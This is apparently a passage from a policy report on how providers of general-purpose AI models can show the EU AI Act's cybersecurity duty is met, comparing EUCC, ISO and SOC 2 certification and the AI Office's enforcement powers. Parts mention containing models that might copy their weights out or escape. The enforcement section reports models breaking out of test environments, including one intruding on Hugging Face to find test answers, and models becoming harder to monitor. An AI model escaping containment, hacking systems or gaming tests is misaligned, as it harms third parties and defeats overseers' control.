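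The high level also covers a wide range. The EUCC uses the Common Criteria's scale for vulnerability testing, which runs from 1 to 5. Steps 1 and 2 count as substantial, and steps 3 to 5 as high. At step 3, evaluators assume an attacker with what the Common Criteria call "enhanced-basic" ability. They assume a highly capable attacker only at step 5. Two products with high certificates can therefore have withstood attacks of very different strength. The label must show the step number next to the level, so a careful buyer can see the difference.

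### How a chip gets its certificate

The Code requires signatories to keep their encryption keys on chips called Trusted Platform Modules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024), the legal act that set up the EUCC, lists these chips among the products suitable for testing at the top two steps. Suppose a chipmaker wants a high certificate for one.

The chipmaker first decides whether the evaluators should look at the whole product or only a part, and the certificate or the accompanying report must make this scope clear. The chipmaker then writes a "security target", which describes how customers will use the chip, what could go wrong and which security functions deal with that. The laboratory will test the chip against this document, so the result depends on what the chipmaker claims in it. If the chipmaker could leave out physical tampering, a chip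 might pass even though a thief with the right equipment could read the keys out of it.

Protection profiles limit this freedom. A protection profile is a set of security requirements for a category of products, and the chipmaker can base its security target on it. A profile can be certified only by a public body, or by a private one with the national authority's approval for that particular profile. For certain kinds of hardware, including these chips, the scheme also has common documents on how to test them, so laboratories in different countries should try roughly the same attacks.

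The chipmaker also has to justify the assurance level it wants, and the certification body checks whether that level suits the risks. The chipmaker then hands over its evidence, which can include the source code, and must describe how it handles vulnerability reports. It may also submit results from earlier certifications, which the laboratory can reuse if they are genuine and still relevant.

The laboratory tests the functions independently, looks for weaknesses and writes up its findings. For a high certificate, the national authority must first authorise the laboratory, which it does only after structured interviews and a review of at least one pilot evaluation. The certification body, which must work independently of the laboratory, then checks that the findings fit the evidence and that the laboratory applied the standard correctly. It issues a certificate only if both the laboratory's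 evaluation and its own review end without objection. It also writes a certification report and sends copies to the national authority and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Before receiving the certificate, the chipmaker has to sign several commitments. The most demanding is that the chips it sells under the certificate will be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated.

If the certification body issues the certificate on 1 March 2027, the certificate can normally last until 1 March 2032. Until it expires, the chipmaker has to watch for new vulnerabilities. If the chipmaker finds one that attackers could exploit, it must tell the certification body, which informs the national authority. The certification body also monitors the chip, using complaints and vulnerability reports.

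The national authority adds spot checks, the closest thing in this scheme to a surveillance audit. Each year it must sample at least 4% of certificates, chosen by risk, and the certification body then reviews those products again with the laboratory's help. If the authority sampled only the minimum and chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being sampled at least once in five years (1 − 0.96^5). The authority should sample risky products more often and others less, so many certificates could go the full five years without a routine check by the authority.

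Suppose the certification body discovers on 5 June 2028 that the chipmaker has been selling a modified chip under the old certificate. It gives the chipmaker at most 30 days, until 5 July, to fix the problem. If the chipmaker doesn't propose a suitable remedy, the certification body must suspend or withdraw the certificate. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, although the national authority can extend it to a year in total. A suspended certificate is still valid, but the chipmaker must stop advertising it and tell its customers why it was suspended. If the chipmaker keeps breaking its commitments, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

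A modified product can still be certified. The chipmaker could have asked for a review, after which the certification body can issue a new certificate with a different scope. The European Commission (2025) has since revised the rules on certifying a whole series of products and on "assurance continuity", meaning how certification continues when a product changes.

### Auditing how a company manages security

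An AI company that wants a certificate for its organisation, and not just for a chip it has bought, usually chooses ISO/IEC 27001. ISO and the IEC publish the standard but don't carry out audits. Private certification bodies do that, and national accreditation bodies check the auditors.

The company again starts by choosing the scope, and here it has even more freedom. It might include the whole business, or only the staff and servers behind its chatbot for corporate customers. The narrower scope could exclude the research cluster where the company trains new models, and the unreleased weights. The certificate states the scope, but a company's website may show only the logo.

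Within that scope, the company works out its security risks and decides how to deal with them. It compares its measures with the 93 controls in an annex to the standard's 2022 edition, which include background checks, encryption and backups. It doesn't have to adopt all of them, but it must list the ones that apply and justify leaving any out. Unlike the Code, ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require a company to plan for any particular attacker.

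The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, they check whether staff do what the documents prescribe. For example, they might pick 20 former employees and look up when the company closed their accounts. If five of the accounts are still open, the auditors record a nonconformity. The company has to correct major nonconformities before it gets the certificate, but for minor ones a plan to correct them is enough. Someone at the certification body who wasn't on the audit team makes the final decision.

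If the company gets its certificate on 1 March 2027, it has a first surveillance audit by 1 March 2028 and another in 2029. These audits are shorter than the original one and cover only part of the system: earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits and a selection of other topics. The certificate runs out on 1 March 2030 unless the company has a full recertification audit before then. The certification body can suspend the certificate earlier, usually for no more than six months, if the system persistently fails to meet the requirements or the company won't allow the audits. If the company doesn't solve the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

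Auditors therefore check every ISO-certified company each year, while an EUCC product may never be spot-checked. But the EUCC laboratory attacks the product, whereas ISO auditors mostly look at records, interview staff and watch them work. They can ask for penetration test results but don't carry out the tests themselves.

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern for AI. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, the standard requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have certificates, at least some of which cover only parts of their AI operations. The standard dates from December 2023, and a companion standard for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025. The UK's accreditation service accredited its first certification body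 for this work in January 2026.

According to CEPA, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but doesn't guarantee that nobody can misuse its model. It is not a security certificate. The company may well consider theft of the weights among those risks, but the auditor wouldn't test the defences against it.

The two standards share a structure, so a company that already has one certificate can add the other with less effort. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) examines what they would still miss by comparing the IT-Grundschutz of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, a more technical framework compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with an ENISA framework for securing AI. It finds that the German framework's existing modules on matters such as cloud use, backups and data protection also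 suit AI systems, but that four new ones are needed, on governance, data, models and platforms. The paper deals with high-risk AI systems and mainly with organisations that use AI, so its list can't be carried over directly to companies that develop the largest models. It does suggest that an ordinary security audit alone won't cover AI.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

In a SOC 2 engagement, the company's management describes a system, such as the service through which customers use its models, and asserts that the controls protecting it are suitable. An independent accounting firm then examines those statements using the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security category is compulsory, and the other four (availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy) are optional. A company could therefore get a report without the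 confidentiality criteria, even though the main concern here is the secrecy of its model weights.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months, and lists the tests and their results. Type 2 is much more useful for judging whether a company is actually guarding its weights. If the policy requires a review of access rights every quarter, the accountants can ask for the records of each review, and a missing one will appear in the report as an exception.

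A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but customers tend to want one from the past year, so companies get a new one annually. There is also normally nothing to withdraw. If the controls were inadequate, the accountants qualify their opinion or give an adverse one, and the company can still hand over the report. A customer who asks only whether a company "has SOC 2" may not learn that the opinion was qualified or adverse.

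The full report is usually available only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential, which is less of an obstacle for a regulator than for the public. The AI Office could learn more from a Type 2 report than from an ISO certificate, because the report describes the system, the individual tests and the failures, while a certificate is often a single page.

### Whether a model can be the certified object

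Article 55 of the AI Act is about protecting a model and its physical infrastructure, so the most natural certificate would be one for the model. But European Union law has no certification category for models. Under the Cybersecurity Act, a scheme can cover only products, services, processes and managed security services, each with its own definition.

A product is "an element or a group of elements of a network or information system". A model running on a server could fit that definition, and perhaps its weights could too. But a laboratory evaluates a product by testing its security functions, such as how it checks passwords or encrypts data. A file of weights has no such functions and depends entirely on the servers, keys and people around it for its security, so the laboratory would have little to test.

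The rule that the product must stay "strictly identical" would also be hard to apply to AI models. A chip stays the same for years, but a company may release several versions of a model in one year and change the computers it trains on between releases.

A service consists wholly or mainly of transmitting, storing, retrieving or processing information, so online access to a chatbot qualifies. A certificate for the service would give customers some information about how the company handles their data, and it might cover the servers that hold the released weights. It wouldn't necessarily cover unreleased models or the researchers who work on them.

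The best fit is a process, meaning the activities needed to design, develop, deliver or maintain a product or service. Training a model, storing its weights and releasing it are such activities, if the model or the access to it counts as a product or service. A scheme for this process could cover the weights from the first stage of training until the company deletes them, much like the AI Act's duty. But it would need agreed requirements and a way to test them. The EUCC provides neither, and it covers processes only in the case of protection profiles.

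An EU amendment that took effect in February 2025 added managed security services to the list. These include penetration testing and incident handling for other organisations. A firm that tests an AI company's defences could have that work certified once a scheme exists, but the AI company's own security team could not, because it doesn't serve a third party.

The Act does not provide for certifying whole companies. A Commission proposal from January 2026 would change that by letting organisations certify their "cyber posture". For now, a provider that wants to be assessed as an organisation needs an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report, and either one covers only the scope the provider has chosen.

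### What the certificates leave out of Appendix 4

A provider could combine several certificates and compare them with the Code's detailed security measures. The table assumes the best case, in which the provider has bought certified products wherever it can and has put all its systems in scope, including those for research.

| Part of Appendix 4 | EUCC | ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Left uncovered |
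|---|---|---|---|---|
| General security | Individual products, such as firewalls | Most of it | Very little | A zero-trust network, unless the company has chosen one |
| Protection of unreleased weights | The chip that stores the keys | Access control and encryption in general | Very little | A full registry of copies; confidential computing |
| Hardened interfaces | Nothing specific | Lists of who has access, and reviews of them | Very little | Limits on how much data can leave through an interface |
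| Insider threats | Nothing | Background checks and training | Origin and quality of training data | Stopping a model from copying itself out |
| Assurance | Attacks on the certified product | Audits and incident response | Audits of AI management | Attempts to steal the weights, judged against the Security Goal |

The gaps are mostly in the measures that are specific to AI companies. General standards cover access control and staff training thoroughly, because any bank or hospital needs them. But few other businesses have a single file that is worth more to a thief than everything else they own, and when these standards were developed, no business had to worry about software that might try to escape on its own.

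A provider can close some of the gaps without a new scheme. ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company add its own controls, so a provider could add a registry of model weights, and the auditors would check that it keeps one. Under SOC 2, it could describe its confidential computing as a control and ask the accountants to test it. These additions are voluntary, however, so two companies with the same certificate may have undergone quite different tests.

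Combining certificates also doesn't test how the parts work together. A certified chip can store a key securely while a badly configured server sends the decrypted weights to anyone who requests them. An auditor may find the mistake in the server's settings, but may just as easily check a different server. Only the attempt to steal the weights, in the bottom row of the table, tests all the defences at once.

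ISO/IEC 27001 does, however, include controls on how a company deals with its suppliers, which Appendix 4 of the Code leaves out. A signatory with a company-wide ISO certificate would have had an outsider look at part of its supply chain.

### One scheme finished, one stalled

With the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, the European Commission hoped to make EU certification much broader by replacing national schemes with European ones that every member state would recognise. The framework's potential "remains largely untapped" because so few schemes exist, according to the Commission's *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026).

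The EUCC, the first scheme, took 55 months from start to adoption according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026), the longer document behind that review, and 57 months according to the shorter one. The difference probably comes from the starting point. The implementing regulation is dated 31 January 2024, which is 57 months after April 2019, when the EU adopted the Cybersecurity Act, and 55 months after the end of June 2019, when the Act entered into force.

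The staff evaluation is also inconsistent about the end date. Its main text puts the adoption in January 2024, but an annex puts it in May 2025, which would mean that the scheme had taken almost six years. The annex is wrong, because the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 7 February 2024. Most of the regulation began to apply in February 2025, a year after it entered into force, so May 2025 is not the date of application either.

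The staff evaluation attributes the delay to several causes. Nobody had experience drafting such a scheme, officials struggled to turn ENISA's technical draft into a legal text, and the Commission was short of staff. The Commission's priorities also changed when it proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, in September 2022. These explanations come largely from interviews with the people involved, and the evaluators held only 13 on certification. But the interviewees included Commission officials, who had little reason to exaggerate the Commission's staffing problems.

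The EUCC should have been easier to develop than the other schemes because it built on an agreement under which 12 member states and Norway already recognised each other's Common Criteria certificates. The standard, the laboratories and the testing methods therefore already existed.

The cloud scheme, the EUCS, had no such head start and has made less progress. The Commission asked ENISA for it in November 2019. Governments then disagreed over whether providers should have to keep data on servers within the EU (data localisation) and how far to protect the data from foreign governments. The second question is hard to settle by testing, because a cloud provider can have excellent security and still have to obey a court in its home country. In the consultation, nine out of ten stakeholders who commented on the scheme were worried about the certification process becoming political. In early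 2026, Cullen International, a research firm that follows European regulation, reported that the final draft was still pending.

Many AI companies train and run models in rented data centres, so an EU cloud certificate would have covered much of the infrastructure around the model weights. Without one, a provider can point to its cloud company's ISO certificates or to a national scheme, since member states may keep their own schemes until a European one replaces them.

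The staff evaluation found other signs of weak capacity. One member state had seven times as many staff as another for similar work on issuing certificates. This gap would matter for a scheme at the high level, where national authorities issue the certificates or decide who may issue them. Companies told the evaluators that they often relied on ISO/IEC standards instead of ENISA's schemes.

The European Commission's 2026 report discusses no certification scheme for AI models. It mentions 5G networks and cloud services, but refers to AI only as a new technology for which certification could be useful. ENISA set up a working group on the cybersecurity of AI in 2020 to map threats and develop security measures, not to draft a scheme. Pötsch suggested a technical domain for high-risk AI systems within the Common Criteria as a possible starting point, like the existing domain for smart cards and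 similar chips. Laboratories would then have common methods for testing these AI systems. However, his proposal was for Germany's evaluators and did not extend to the models that Article 55 covers.

If the Commission asked for an AI scheme in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for the EUCC, the scheme would arrive in August 2031. The Commission's 2026 proposal would limit the development of a scheme to 12 months, which would move the date to January 2028. That would be a tight deadline even for a familiar technology, and for AI the drafters would first have to settle how a laboratory can test whether a company's model weights are safe from theft.

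## What each route is worth in law, and how the duty is enforced

Until the EU has a certification scheme for AI, a provider has to prove its security by the means that the AI Act already recognises. These differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. If a provider complies with a harmonised standard, the Commission has to show that the provider's security is still inadequate, but a provider that submits a certificate has to show that the certificate covers the right things and that they are enough.

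| Means of proof | Legal effect for the cybersecurity duty | Available in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty | No, none exists |
| Common specifications written by the Commission | The same presumption | No, the Commission must request a standard first |
| The Code | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but there is no presumption | Yes |
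| EU cybersecurity certificate | Evidence among "alternative adequate means" | Yes, for products such as chips |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report | Evidence among "alternative adequate means" | Yes |

### A presumption that no provider can use yet

In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, Article 40 applies this presumption to general-purpose models as well as high-risk AI systems, and a standard may cover only part of a single duty. For example, a standard might cover the encryption of model weights but not background checks on staff. If the AI Office doubted the encryption of a provider that complied with the standard, the Office would have to prove that it was inadequate, but the provider would still have to show that its background checks were adequate.

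The Act tells the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems without undue delay and, "as applicable", for models. More than a year after the Act entered into force in August 2024, the Commission had not requested any for models. The amending regulation of July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), adds another instruction to request standards, but it concerns high-risk systems and the EU's product laws.

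Without a standardisation request, the Commission can't write common specifications either, because Article 41 allows them only after a request has failed to produce a suitable standard. The Act's one other fallback is Article 56(9), which lets the Commission set common rules for model providers if the code of practice proves inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board have found the Code adequate, so they would first have to reverse that finding. They could do so, because Article 56(6) requires them to keep evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives.

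If a standard appears, the Code will lose some of its legal role, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". Taken literally, this wording would mean that a standard on cybersecurity alone ends reliance on the Code for all four duties in the article. It makes more sense to apply the limit to each duty separately, so that a signatory could still use the Code to show, for example, that it evaluates its models properly.

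### How much the Code proves

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code confirms that providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity. The Commission could find a signatory's protection inadequate even if the signatory had carried out every measure in Appendix 4, for example because its Security Goal left out a foreign state with an obvious interest in the model.

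The Commission would be in an awkward position if it did so, because it has itself assessed the Code as adequate. The signatory could argue that it was entitled to trust that assessment, though no court has yet ruled on how strong that argument is. The argument should be strongest where the Code is specific. For example, a signatory that encrypts its weights with a 256-bit key can point to the exact measure it followed. It has less to point to in a dispute over something the Code leaves to the signatory's judgement, such as which attackers to expect.

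The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code. That power would also have let the Commission give a code "a general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act never defined. It may have meant only that authorities throughout the EU had to accept the code as a way of demonstrating compliance. But it could also have made the code the only standard, even for companies that hadn't signed it, and ruled out using a certificate instead. With the power gone, the question no longer matters, and providers can still demonstrate compliance by other means.

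### Certificates count for systems, not models

Under Article 42(2), high-risk AI systems with an EU certificate are presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. In July 2026, lawmakers added a paragraph to Article 42 under which high-risk systems that meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting those requirements. They added nothing for general-purpose AI models.

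A company that sells software for screening job applicants could one day use an EU certificate to shift the burden of proof to the authority. Somewhat oddly, the developer of the model inside that software could not do the same for its duty under Article 55, although a theft from the developer would probably do more damage.

The Commission weighs a model provider's certificate like any other evidence. It may find the certificate convincing, but the Act does not require it to.

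### Four cases

A company might have an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the whole organisation and a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report but not have signed the Code. According to the Commission's FAQ, it has to report its security measures to the AI Office and should explain how they ensure compliance. The FAQ suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the measures with those in the Code.

The company would go through Appendix 4 and mark what its auditors have already checked, such as access rights, staff background checks and incident handling. For each remaining item, including the registry of every copy of the weights, confidential computing and the containment of models that might copy themselves out, it would have to describe a control of its own or argue that it reaches the same result in another way. It would also have to say which attackers its security can withstand, because neither the certificate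 nor the report covers that. The two documents would save the company some explaining, but on their own they would leave the most important questions unanswered. The company would also have to prove separately that it meets the other duties in Article 55, such as evaluating its models.

A company that rejected the Code still measures itself against it if it does a gap analysis. The FAQ isn't binding and mentions the analysis only as an example, so the company could use RAND's security levels instead. But the AI Office evidently has the Code in mind. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes providers' choice in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as signing the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way".

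Suppose a signatory hires outside testers, and they find a copy of unreleased weights on a research server that isn't in the registry. The discovery alone doesn't mean the signatory has broken the law. The Act requires adequate protection, and a company that finds a gap through its own tests and closes it within days can argue that its system works. The legal danger comes from leaving the gap open. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, and a company that had known about the server for six months would struggle to show that its infringement was neither.

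The testers' report belongs in the signatory's next Model Report, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it. That exception probably wouldn't hold up against a formal request under Article 91, which obliges the provider to supply the information, because a private agreement doesn't normally excuse a company from a legal obligation. The signatory wouldn't be safer if it had never hired testers, since the Commission could treat the failure to look as negligence, though that would be harder to prove than if the signatory had ignored a report.

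The signatory might also appeal to the FAQ, where the AI Office accepts that signatories may need time to implement the Code fully, for example its cybersecurity measures, and promises to treat such signatories as acting in good faith. But the reason it gives is that the Code had only just come out in July 2025. A company that signed in August 2025 has had 16 months by December 2026, so that reason is weaker.

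A provider can also sign part of the Code. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It can therefore rely on the Code for cybersecurity but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on documentation and copyright. A company that signed only the chapters on transparency and copyright would be in the same position on cybersecurity as one that had signed nothing. According to the FAQ, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits "in that respect".

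The legal basis for partial signatures is weak. Article 56(7) allows only providers without systemic-risk models to limit themselves to the duties that apply to all models. The Commission accepts xAI's partial signature anyway, and a court challenge seems unlikely. The FAQ also lets companies without a systemic-risk model sign the Safety and Security chapter voluntarily if they specify which models they will apply it to. Such a company takes on work before it has any Article 55 duties to show compliance with.

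In the last case, a provider trains its models in a rented data centre whose owner holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering the building, the guards and the network equipment. Article 55(1)(d) requires protection for both the model and its physical infrastructure, and the certificate is relevant only to the infrastructure. The owner's auditors checked who could enter the building, but not which of the provider's engineers could log in from home and download the weights.

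The provider remains responsible for securing both the model and its physical infrastructure, whoever owns the data centre. It could supplement the data centre's certificate with its own registry of copies of the weights, its rules for handling encryption keys and its access logs. It should also check where else the weights are held. If it uses three data centres and only two have certificates, it lacks that evidence for the third, which a thief would have most reason to target.

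### From a question to a fine

Only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it has entrusted this work to the AI Office. To see how its powers would apply to security, suppose an engineer knows that her employer keeps copies of unreleased weights on unregistered servers.

An insider who knows of a security problem can report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the tool lets whistleblowers remain anonymous, follow the progress of their reports and answer further questions through a secure inbox. It may be the most useful channel for security problems, since few outsiders would know about them. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain under Article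 89(2), but they rarely see how the developer guards its weights. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Office to a model that poses a concrete risk.

The AI Office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Commission can then use Article 91 to request documents, such as the registry, the access logs and the reports of any outside tests. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

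If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it. This power is much better suited to testing a model's behaviour than its security. The Commission can demand access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which customers' software uses a model. Experts with API access could learn whether the model will help design a weapon, but hardly anything about who could steal it. They could learn more from the source code of the provider's access controls, if the Commission is entitled to that code as well as the model's. The article does not allow officials to enter and search a data centre.

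The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a right to inspect AI systems, including most chatbots that a company has built on its own model, but not the models themselves. Under the new Article 75a, officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may use what they find only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also contains the model duties, so inspecting a chatbot could in principle produce evidence about how the weights behind it are protected. The officials would need a reason to inspect the chatbot, though, and the largest providers have their main sites in the US, where the article does not apply.

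The next power, in Article 93, has a gap where cybersecurity should be. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and representatives, but the provision leaves out Article 55. To make the provider complete its registry, the Commission would have to rely on something else:

- It can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.
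- It can restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. That would be a drastic response to an incomplete registry, and a recall can't bring back a stolen file.
- It can accept commitments that the provider offers during a structured dialogue about a systemic risk, and make them binding.

The last option is probably the most practical for security. A provider that wants to avoid a formal finding has a reason to offer fixes, and the Commission gets a legal obligation more precise than "adequate" protection.

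The Commission can also fine the provider for infringing Article 55 itself. Under Article 101, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that hid the servers could therefore be fined for hiding them even if the Commission never proved that its security was inadequate.

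The size of a fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission can also count it in a provider's favour if the provider has made commitments under a code of practice and kept them.

### Signatories and everyone else

Every provider with a systemic-risk model faces the same powers and the same maximum fines, but the AI Office uses them differently depending on whether the provider has signed the Code. The Commission promises in its FAQ to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and says they will benefit from "increased trust". Providers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, at any time in a model's life, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing.

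These statements describe how the AI Office intends to work, and a provider couldn't easily enforce them in court. The advantage they describe is still real, because a signatory that submits a long Model Report twice a year has already answered many of the questions the Office would ask. But the report also gives the Office more to question. If it describes monthly access reviews and the signatory's logs record none since spring, the report is part of the evidence against the signatory.

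The Commission can fine a provider for failing to meet the duty in the Act, but not for breaching the Code itself. A broken commitment under the Code would only be evidence of that failure. Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time. That would end their reporting commitments under the Code but not their duty under the Act, and the Commission could still send them requests under Article 91.

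The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will have to decide whether to sign each updated text. The FAQ doesn't cover what happens to a company that prefers to stay with the old version.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The 24th is more plausible because it was a Monday, while the 29th was a Saturday, and because Mätzler's firm represents providers.

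One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other set, on safety and security, covered outside evaluations, the monitoring of models after release, and the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission therefore asked about cybersecurity in its first month of enforcement. It has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions on Article 55.

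The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. For AI systems, the amended Act lets a company decline to answer a simple request, but not a request by formal decision. Article 91, on models, makes no such distinction. A provider must supply what the Commission requests, and risks a fine if it treats a "simple" request as optional.

In September, the Commission linked further requests to a series of incidents in which models left their test environments. In one, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of test answers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most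 advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news report. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it.

In these incidents, the models broke into other people's systems. The incidents weren't thefts, since the reports don't describe anyone copying the models' weights. They are still related to the cybersecurity duty because they cast doubt on the sandboxes that the Code requires to stop a model from copying itself out. A model that can reach the internet when its developers believe it can't might also be able to copy out its weights.

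In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not gone beyond requests for information by early December, and it had not announced a fine, a binding commitment or a restriction on any model under these powers. That is unsurprising after four months, and the Commission would start by collecting documents in any case. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as they did under earlier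 EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. The Commission has shown that it will fine large technology companies under other laws. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms.

Others want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for it to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines as needed. They also argued that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations, for example of computing power and evaluation results, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The argument applies at least as well to security, where the AI Office has no right to inspect the place where a provider keeps its model.

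### When a certificate turns out to be faulty

A certificate can be wrong because its holder has stopped meeting the requirements or because the assessor missed something. Either way, the certification body normally sets a deadline for correcting the problem and suspends or withdraws the certificate if the holder fails to do so. Article 44(3) of the AI Act similarly requires the notified body for a high-risk system to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The notified body must give reasons and allow an appeal, and Article 45 requires it to inform its national authority and the other notified bodies.

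When a model provider loses an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the private auditor has no duty under the AI Act to tell the AI Office or anyone else. A signatory to the Code of Practice that had cited the certificate in its Model Report would have to update the report if the loss undermined the case made there. No such rule applies to a provider that had offered the certificate as an alternative means of compliance, so the AI Office might find out about the loss only by asking again.

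Losing a certificate doesn't infringe Article 55, because the provider never needed one to comply. The provider does lose a piece of evidence, and it may lose customers. For EU certificates, member states set the penalties for breaking a scheme's rules under the Cybersecurity Act. The provider can be fined under the AI Act if it misleads the Commission. A company that answered an Article 91 request by citing a certificate it knew was suspended would risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

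If the certificate was valid but wrong, the provider has a better defence. Because the Commission must show intent or negligence, the provider could argue that it reasonably relied on a qualified auditor who had found no problems. That argument would be weak if the weights were stolen from a research server that the provider had chosen to leave out of the certificate's scope.

A certificate is stricter than a signature in one respect, because someone outside the company can revoke it, often within months, even if no one has been harmed. The Commission's FAQ has no procedure for removing a company from the list of signatories, so a signatory with poor security stays on it until it withdraws, unless the AI Office decides otherwise. The Office's main sanctions come through the slower procedures of the AI Act, but they are much heavier, since an ISO auditor can't fine anyone or take a model off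 the market.

### Could a new Cybersecurity Act change this?

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The new act would make cyber posture certifiable, and its Article 78 would introduce a presumption of conformity for European certificates. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, welcomes this presumption in its position paper *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) because a single certificate could then be sufficient evidence under several laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS 2, a directive on the security of essential services such as energy and health care. Certification would remain voluntary under Article 71(3).

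The presumption could arguably extend to Article 55 of the AI Act, which imposes a cybersecurity duty. Pingen's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* (2026) describes the certificates as possible proof of compliance with various EU cybersecurity obligations. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission suggests that cyber posture certificates could also help companies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation. Like the AI Act, that regulation is not mainly about cybersecurity, so the idea extends beyond cybersecurity laws.

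But the memorandum describes the savings for companies as "starting with" those under NIS 2. Its survey of existing cybersecurity laws covers banks, electricity and aviation but not the AI Act. Under the current Cybersecurity Act, a certificate leads to a presumption of conformity only where another EU law provides for one, and the AI Act does so only for high-risk systems. If the new Act keeps that condition, Parliament and the Council would also have to amend the AI Act's chapter on models to give certified providers the presumption. They amended the AI Act in July 2026, six months after the proposal, but left Article 55(2) unchanged. If the new Act drops the condition, lawyers would have to reconcile it with Article 55(2), which reserves the presumption for harmonised standards.

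The proposal could extend to Article 55, but a provider would be unwise to plan on it. Even a favourable text would probably help only in part. A cyber posture scheme for hospitals and power companies would test staff training, backups and incident handling, and the presumption would probably cover only those areas. A model provider with such a certificate would still have to explain how it protects its weights.

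The proposal is also not yet law. It follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the European Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text, according to Parliament's summary of the file, *Cybersecurity Act 2*. In July 2026, BusinessEurope was still pressing both institutions for changes. It wanted a certificate to replace documentation, not just add to it, with no further evidence required by national authorities. Its strongest objections were to another part of the proposal, which would let the Commission restrict suppliers from countries it considers a security concern. BusinessEurope doubts whether the EU treaties allow the Commission to make such decisions, and it wants compensation for companies that have to replace equipment.

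A dispute over suppliers could therefore hold up the rules on certificates, much as the argument about foreign governments' access to data held up the cloud scheme. The proposed 12-month limit for preparing a new scheme would apply only once the law is in force, and the Commission would still have to decide that AI models needed a scheme.

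## What each route costs a provider

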